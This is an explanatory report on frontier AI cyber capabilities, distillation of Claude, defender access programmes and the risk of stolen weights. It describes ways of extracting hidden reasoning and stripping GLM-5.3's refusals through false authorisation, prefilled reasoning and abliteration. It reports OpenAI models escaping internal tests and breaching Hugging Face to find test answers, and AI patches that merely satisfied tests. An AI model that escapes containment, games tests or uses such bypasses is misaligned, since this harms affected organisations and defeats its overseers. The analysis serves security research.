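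The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is the most valuable material, because it shows the student model how to solve a problem. Developers usually show customers only a summary of it, but Anthropic describes several ways around this. The Chinese company Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning in its answer. Moonshot saved a code that Claude's API returns in place of the hidden reasoning, then got Claude to turn it back into text in a new session.

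In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic competes with these companies and is the only source for the figures.

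At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account. A developer might well notice that many requests from one customer. But Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account made fewer than six requests a day. Accounts like that look normal, so the developer has to find what connects them.

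Even then, banned users may just switch to other accounts. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba moved to another pool. Google had more success against a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts, which its systems recognised in real time, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026).

Google also observes that people who wanted a company's technology used to have to break in, but can now try to clone selected abilities through ordinary API access. For a company that wants a better programming assistant, distillation may well be an adequate substitute for theft. Distillation could also improve a model's hacking skills. Anthropic found that a student model can gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little about cybersecurity. That fits Moonshot's experiment, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro kept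 most of its improvement in exploitation after the company removed the security material from its training.

But distillation is a poor way to copy the abilities that an API blocks. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles and tried to collect solutions from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards spoiled so much of the material that Z.ai gave up on Fable. Z.ai's staff then turned to another American company's top model because they judged its safeguards weaker, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, which the public can't use.

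Some of GLM-5.3's skill may therefore have come from an American model as well as from Z.ai's own training, though nobody has published how much. Even with any such help, GLM-5.3 remained well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits. So distillation reduces the need to steal weights for general skills, but reduces it much less for writing the hardest exploits, as long as the safeguards hold.

### Misuse that the reports leave out

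Company reports can't show how much misuse goes undetected. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so the study covers only misuse it had detected. It used the findings to update its classifiers, which should help it catch similar attackers, but perhaps not those who behave differently.

Such a sample can greatly understate the share of careful attackers. Suppose that 100 careless groups and 100 careful ones misuse a model, and that the developer catches 80% of the careless groups and 10% of the careful ones. It would find 80 careless groups and 10 careful ones, so careful groups would seem to make up a ninth of the total instead of half. A developer with worse monitoring would find fewer cases and might appear to have less misuse.

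The published cases aren't typical of the misuse that companies do catch, either. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, so its report probably makes average attackers look more capable than they are. Some detections also depend on outside help. For example, Anthropic first found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from investigators at the All Eyes on Wagner project.

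Each developer also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

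This case involved propaganda rather than hacking, but it shows how logs can help and where they fall short. The refusal didn't stop the campaign, and OpenAI might never have known that it went ahead if the user hadn't come back to have a progress report edited. Other progress reports from the same user described an effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI learned about these activities because one official was careless, and it would have found nothing in its logs about the work of a more discreet colleague.

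### What a state service gains from secrecy

An intelligence service that uses a foreign company's API reveals to that company whom it is interested in. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one hacking group ask Gemini about particular email accounts and soon afterwards send deceptive emails to all of them, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. In principle, a developer that recognises such a request before the attack starts can warn the targets.

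Using another country's API may not solve the problem. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. In two cases, users unknowingly gave sensitive information to an American company. One, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought Moonshot's Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The other, who worked with data from a Russian defence agency, exposed working login details for a government database through DeepSeek.

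A service can avoid this by running a model on its own computers. The Chinese police operation that OpenAI uncovered used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen this way. Even so, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more sets of China-based propagandists who used ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't tell why they preferred it. The Chinese and Russian spies in Anthropic's reports also used Claude despite the risk of exposure. They may have found it more capable or convenient, or doubted that anyone would catch them.

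With stolen weights, a leading hacking agency would not have to choose between a strong model that the developer monitors and a weaker one it can run privately. Secrecy might matter more to such an agency than to a criminal gang, because the agency already has people who can write exploits and has more to lose if its targets find out. Secrecy would be especially important for zero-days, which lose much of their value once a developer sees them in its logs and can have them fixed.

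There is little public evidence so far that states are trying to steal models for this purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed groups it tracked in 2025, though it might not have been able to detect a successful theft. A state can also get the same secrecy by downloading a model like GLM-5.3, so stealing a frontier model would gain it only the difference in skill between the two.

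## What vetted defenders gain from privileged access

A theft of model weights also weakens a developer's ability to favour defenders over attackers. Defenders keep their accounts, and some of their uses of the model work as well as before. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview helped staff at one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. It could have done that even if a thief had a copy. But defenders lose exclusive use of the model, at first only to the thief. Other attackers still lack it unless the thief sells or publishes it.

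Exclusive use matters most when defenders are finding and fixing flaws, because other people might find the same flaws first. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes meant to give defenders a head start.

### Grades of access

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen. Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026, included 11 outside partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. At launch, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of these provide services such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

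OpenAI relies more on checking who users are. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and in April its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could also use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a move from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets their most sensitive abilities.

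OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the grades handle a request for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 service refuses and offers a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refuses to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also builds the tool for the live attack and demonstrates it on a test server.

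| Access | Who gets it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ordinary service | Anyone | General work, with blocks on exploits |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, including exploits for testing a fix |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks on live systems |
| Project Glasswing | About 50 partners, then some 150 more | Direct use of Mythos Preview and later Mythos 5 |
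| Cyber Verification Program, before October | Approved security teams | Fewer blocks on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models |
| Products built on Mythos 5 | Business customers | Findings, alerts or suggested patches only |

In August, Anthropic added the products in the last row. Its partners can build Mythos 5 into their own security tools, where it runs in the background on a set task. In Anthropic's own scanning product, a person has to approve each patch before anyone applies it. Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program in October into one scheme with three tiers, all of which include a Mythos model.

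Access has also become cheaper. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once a partner's credits ran out. The current version costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That should let more defenders afford regular searches.

How much defenders would lose from a theft depends on the grade of access they have. Between April and June 2026, Glasswing partners had a more capable model than the public could use. Since Anthropic began selling Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, their advantage has mostly been in what they are permitted to do. OpenAI's programme worked that way from the start, since the company didn't intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A thief who stole the ordinary GPT-5.5 weights and trained away the refusals would have roughly what OpenAI reserves for its most trusted customers.

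### What the partners found

After Glasswing's first month, most partners had each found hundreds of flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. The total was over 10,000. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers.

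Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single release, Firefox 150, while testing Mythos Preview. Shortly before, it had worked with a weaker Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. That model found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*).

Some of these totals probably overstate how dangerous the flaws are. In a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. People checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. The software's maintainers have been more sceptical still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for flaws where both were public. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high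 or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

### The fixing backlog

Defenders have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them, at least in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the open-source flaws its models find, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's totals for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
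|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a patch tripled.

An outside count is lower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Garrity used Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, and counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September.

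Anthropic's two records of patches differ, and the gap is growing. In September the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202. By November the dashboard's count had risen by 208 and the ledger's by 15. Garrity's conclusion that fixing has stalled therefore depends on using the ledger. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, which may explain some of the difference. But even by the dashboard's higher count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

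The backlog looks somewhat worse than it is because many of the reports are recent. The ledger listed about 2,100 reported but unfixed flaws in September, so more than half of November's 4,866 had probably been reported less than two months earlier. By convention, maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes the details. The ledger also leaves out much of Glasswing's work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software never appear there.

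Companies seem to fix their own code faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning product, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. OpenAI said in April that its scanner, Codex Security, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 serious flaws. A company can assign an engineer to a flaw the same day, whereas an open-source project may depend on a volunteer with another job.

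Much of the delay comes before a volunteer sees the report. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had been able to review only about 6,000. Checking a flaw means reproducing it, judging how serious it is and writing a report. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates or bugs that maintainers would be unlikely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that it holds many confirmed flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

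Sending more reports moves the work to the maintainers. Some asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed time to design patches, while others asked for every report, unchecked. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had assessed 34, rejecting 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirming six as low severity.

AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably enough to clear the backlog alone. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws, using the settings that OpenAI and Anthropic offer vetted defenders. Both models had a low rate of complete fixes. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The models might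 do better on simpler flaws, but an incomplete patch can be worse than none if it leads a maintainer to think the flaw is fixed.

### Why slow fixing makes a longer head start more valuable

A thief with Mythos could search the same projects and would probably find many of the same flaws, because the thief would be using the same model as the defenders. The backlog is therefore a rough guide to what the thief could attack. The thief would also have to sort real flaws from false alarms, but could do that by trying to exploit them. The thief would need only a few that worked, while a maintainer has to deal with all of them.

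Some evidence suggests that different searchers find the same flaws. Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates in September and about 1,650 in November. Garrity takes the rise as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, though some of the duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own findings. Maintainers had patched at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. If well-meaning researchers keep finding the same flaws, a thief would probably find them too.

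Suppose defenders know of 1,200 flaws and fix 100 a month. If a thief gets the model after three months, 900 flaws are still open; after six months, 600 are. The extra three months of secrecy protect users from attacks on 300 flaws. If defenders fixed 600 a month, they would finish in two months, and delaying the theft from month three to month six would give no extra protection against these flaws.

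Slow fixing extends the period in which a theft would do damage, which gives the developer a reason to guard the weights for longer. But it also means that each extra month of security achieves less. At ten fixes a month, three more months would give maintainers time to fix only 30 more flaws, and the money spent on security might do more good if it were spent on helping them.

Maintainers released about 100 patches a month from May to November, according to Anthropic's dashboard, while new reports arrived more than six times as fast. At that patching rate, they would need nearly four years to clear November's backlog even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. A full year of exclusive use would produce about 1,200 open-source patches at the same rate, not counting partners' fixes to their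 own products.

A head start could be worth more than those numbers imply if maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first. It could also be worth less, because the dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if users haven't installed it.

An undetected theft would be especially harmful. If Anthropic knew that someone had stolen Mythos, it could warn maintainers and partners to hurry, and they might ship rough fixes early. If it didn't know, everyone would keep to the usual 90-day schedule, which works when few attackers are likely to find the same flaw in the meantime.

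### Results without a comparison group

Defenders with a strong model find a great many flaws, according to the programme records. The records can't establish how many of those flaws defenders would have found without special access, or how many attacks the fixes prevented.

Firefox comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had fixed in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But the better model may not account for the whole increase, because Mozilla's engineers may also have searched longer, covered more code or learned from their first attempt. The Opus 4.6 total was also a low base for comparison, and a second round with that model and a larger budget might have found some of the same flaws.

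The scarcity of attacks is just as hard to interpret. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Garrity considers this evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that the head start worked, and maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers had a model able to find them. The rate is also a poor guide to what someone who stole the weights would do, since attackers have so far ignored most published flaws for lack of time.

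A fair test would compare similar organisations with and without access. Anthropic could have randomly chosen which of its 200 or so partners got Mythos in April and which in June, then counted the serious flaws each group still had in July. It admitted partners in two waves, but it chose them for their importance, so the early group was different from the start. The organisations in OpenAI's programme are also unusual. The first ones that OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names include Goldman Sachs, Cisco and CrowdStrike, which already had strong security teams.

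Even that test would measure the benefit of access, not of exclusive access. Partners would have found just as many flaws if a thief had taken the model on the first day. To measure what exclusivity adds, we would have to know which flaws attackers would have used in the meantime. The best available evidence comes from modeling, such as the game by Landolt and colleagues, in which defenders did much better when their model was stronger than the attackers'.

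### More servers to steal from

Whether serving defenders creates more places to steal weights from depends on what each partner receives. Glasswing's partners have accounts, not copies of the weights, so two hundred partners mean two hundred more organisations whose passwords or contractors could give an intruder access to the model, as happened with Mythos Preview on the day it launched. Anthropic's security requirements for new partners address that risk, as does OpenAI's rule that users of its most permissive models must protect their accounts against phishing.

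Hosting a model in the cloud puts its weights on the servers that run it. Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic doesn't say who controls the weights on each service or how many copies exist, so outsiders can't tell how much cloud hosting adds to the risk of theft.

The weakest host's security can matter more than the number of hosts. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of four hosts has an independent 1% chance per year of losing the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 4%. If one of the four is careless and has a 5% chance, the total rises to almost 8%. Moving the model to a large cloud company might reduce the risk, because that company may protect its data centres better than a young AI company could.

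Defenders' programmes are probably a small part of this problem by now. Anthropic has described Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's weights, as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Serving that many people takes far more hardware than serving a few hundred vetted organisations, so cutting off the defenders would remove very few of the places where a thief could find the weights.

Third-party hosting also makes misuse harder to detect. OpenAI warned that it may have less direct knowledge of who is making a request and why when it comes through another company's platform, and that it might limit access to its permissive models there. A developer can therefore lose some ability to monitor accounts, and with it some control over the model, even though the weights are no less secure.

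### The withdrawal of June 2026

A developer that controls access can favour defenders, but it or a government can also use that control to cut them off. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out on 9 June that AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Three days later, many defenders lost access to the best of those tools.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The government was worried about the Fable 5 bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. Mythos 5's vetted users didn't need the bypass, but they lost access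 too.

Security leaders objected quickly. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 of them signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter asked the commerce secretary and the national cyber director to lift the order. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

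Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days before it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

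During those weeks, defenders could still use Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so they lost only what Mythos 5 could do beyond those models. No public estimate of the harm exists. But a thief with a copy of Mythos 5 would have kept using it, and for almost three weeks would have had a stronger model than the defenders. Theft can therefore give attackers an advantage, and not just equal capability, if defenders depend on access that someone else can switch off.

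### Hugging Face and the blocked requests

A month later, in July 2026, Hugging Face came under attack and found that commercial models wouldn't help it. An AI agent system broke in through the software that processes the datasets users upload. Over a weekend it stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of servers. The attackers were the OpenAI models that had escaped during internal cyber tests. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, and said they had been looking for the answers to a test.

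Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. Its staff then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 actions what the attacker had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, which the providers' safeguards blocked. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and did in hours what would normally have taken days.

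Hugging Face says that closed services refused to help. It didn't name the providers, and outsiders can't tell whether the models themselves refused or separate classifiers stopped the requests. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, cited the case as proof that safeguards had harmed defence. But Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

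Vetted access might have prevented the problem. OpenAI designed Trusted Access for work such as analysing malware, but added Hugging Face to the programme only after the attack. A company can't count on passing identity checks in the middle of a break-in, so defenders who want this access need to enrol beforehand. Vetted access wouldn't have kept the stolen credentials in the log on Hugging Face's own computers, which was the other benefit the company described.

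The incident is also unusually similar to what could happen if someone stole model weights. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and turned off the classifiers it uses for customers, so Hugging Face faced frontier models with few safeguards. Hugging Face contained them with the help of a weaker model that anyone can download. Reading an attacker's log is easier than inventing the attack, so defenders may not need an equally strong model for every task. But these models were searching for test answers, not trying to do damage, and they still took credentials and some internal data before Hugging Face stopped them. A thief who used the same models for ransom or sabotage could have done much more harm that weekend.

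## Open-weight releases as a test of what stolen weights would do

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a model that is strong at hacking, so there is no direct evidence of the damage a stolen one would do. The closest comparison is the open release of such a model. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its weights two weeks later. Since then, any attacker has been able to run it unmonitored, remove its refusals and train it further, as a thief could with a stolen model.

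Z.ai knew the model was risky. Axios reports that the company held back the weights while it tested and strengthened its security controls, and that it planned to let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai later published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them.

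The release is only useful as evidence about theft if GLM-5.3 is close to the models that American companies guard.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually describe the gap as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for models from the first half of 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

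The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work a data analyst might manage to work that usually takes ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On a simulated company network, where a model has to keep a long attack going, GLM-5.2 only got as far as a closed model from November 2025. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also didn't tune its setup for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

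The American centre CAISI reached a similar figure in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It then tested GLM-5.3 and placed it about four months behind the leading American models, according to Antipov's *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (2026). But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model, using an index that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many cyber tests.

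| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's later tests, reported by Antipov | GLM-5.3 | Leading American models | About 4 months |
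| Barry, combined cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 may disagree less than they seem to, because closed models didn't improve smoothly in 2026. On a version of the same index, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared in April. An open model that just equals Mythos Preview is therefore dated to April, and one that scores slightly lower is dated to February, so a small difference in score can add two months to the estimated lag.

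In one respect, these estimates suit the question of theft. They compare GLM-5.3 with what a thief would get, because CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off, and some of those models were available only to selected users. Someone with an ordinary API account, by contrast, could find GLM-5.3 more useful for attacks than a stronger closed model whose safeguards block such use.

In another way the estimates are too short, because they start when a company releases or announces a model, and the company has the finished weights before then. If a thief took the weights two months before release, and open models caught up four to seven months after release, the thief would be ahead for six to nine months.

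### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

When the UK institute published its estimate, it warned that open models might not repeat the sudden improvement seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 didn't fully repeat it in July. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it averaged 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts but built no full exploits on ExploitBench.

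A month later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic's Fasano and colleagues gave each model 410 attempts on ExploitBench, ten for each of its 41 flaws. According to Antipov, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits (12%) and Mythos Preview produced 56 (14%). The difference is too small to establish which model is better. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored around zero.

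On 100 harder tasks from Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched the model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners less than five months earlier, but not Mythos 5, which by then was the better guide to what a thief could steal.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on software whose flaws weren't known in advance. A researcher asked it to look for weaknesses in a Linux version of a popular browser. Within a day, the model had found several zero-days in the JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. This took less than an hour of the researcher's time, according to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the debate over the model. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

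A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two published flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a reliable chain of exploits. The work took eight hours, needed about 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40 in API fees.

### Removing the refusals

GLM-5.3 refused every direct order to attack a remote system in Anthropic's simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues then tried three ways around the refusals.

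When they told the model that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, it went along with the harmful task 64% of the time. They also wrote the opening of the model's private reasoning, so that it continued as if it had already decided to help, and this worked 92% of the time. After they edited the weights with abliteration, a known technique that finds and removes the internal pattern that accompanies refusals, the model agreed every time.

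Fasano and colleagues report that none of these methods worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. But a thief with Claude's weights could try the same edit. In the GLM-5.3 test, Anthropic's first attempt took about 2,200 hours of chip time, worth roughly $4,400, and barely reduced the model's general or cyber abilities. If the cost rose in proportion to model size, editing a model 25 times larger would still cost only about $110,000.

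Users of an open model can also share edited versions of it. Several developers published edited versions of GLM-5.3 within days, so most attackers never had to pay for one. A thief who wanted to keep the theft secret would have to do the editing alone.

The simulation didn't run any code, so it measured whether the model would agree to attack, not whether the attack would succeed. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that unguarded models are dangerous, but outside testers have found strong hacking skills too. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

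The testing company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to other machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. Closed models began to make the same kind of progress with the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

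Irregular also found that some scores for finding flaws may be unreliable. Its testers had planted flaws in open-source code, and GLM-5.3 had memorized some of the original code in training. This contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. A model can spot a planted flaw by comparing the code with the original it memorized, but this doesn't help if the flaw was already in the original.

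### Six versions of Firefox

An experiment at Epoch AI largely avoids the problem of memory, because it used security fixes that Mozilla wrote around or after the time of GLM-5.3's release. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the team played an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They targeted the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each, they gave the model only information that was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to users.

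GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. It succeeded against all six versions, at about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

In one attempt, the model noticed an upcoming fix for a memory bug and worked out how to use the bug to read and change the browser's memory. Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file, so the model studied its crashes, dropped approaches that didn't work and added stages to the attack until the page could reach the file. Xiao and colleagues' tests of Mythos Preview had stopped at the JavaScript engine, so this attack came closer to one that would work on a real user.

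The $1,000 doesn't include setup costs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would also have to pay for some of that setup, but could then reuse it against each new version of Firefox.

Attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws since the spring, yet a model no better at writing exploits found this one in the autumn. The flaw may have been in newer code, in which case defenders have to keep searching as the code changes. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

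Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. Still, the result suggests that stolen weights might help an attacker a lot against the current version of Chrome but only a little against Firefox.

Both browsers now release updates weekly. An attacker who starts work when a version comes out and takes two days to build an exploit can use it for about five days before the next version arrives. Ament and colleagues therefore want developers to keep security fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. If Mozilla had done that, GLM-5.3 wouldn't have had the memory bug to work from.

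No provider's safeguards blocked any of this work. The testers described it as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do.

### What happened after the release

In early October, more than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed. He argued that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more incidents, but that the leak would have sped up existing trouble rather than created a new level of danger. He was answering people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

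The public record seemed to support Lambert. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3* found that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, but warned that this was weak evidence because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one. Five or six weeks is also a short time for attackers to learn a new tool, use it and get caught.

So many critical flaws came to light in the following weeks that some people called the month "Black October". They included PHP2Shell and one affecting GitLab, a platform programmers use to store and manage code. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a change that would force the industry to work differently and cost it a lot. He also gave more credit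 to those who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any earlier full year. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded worldwide in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

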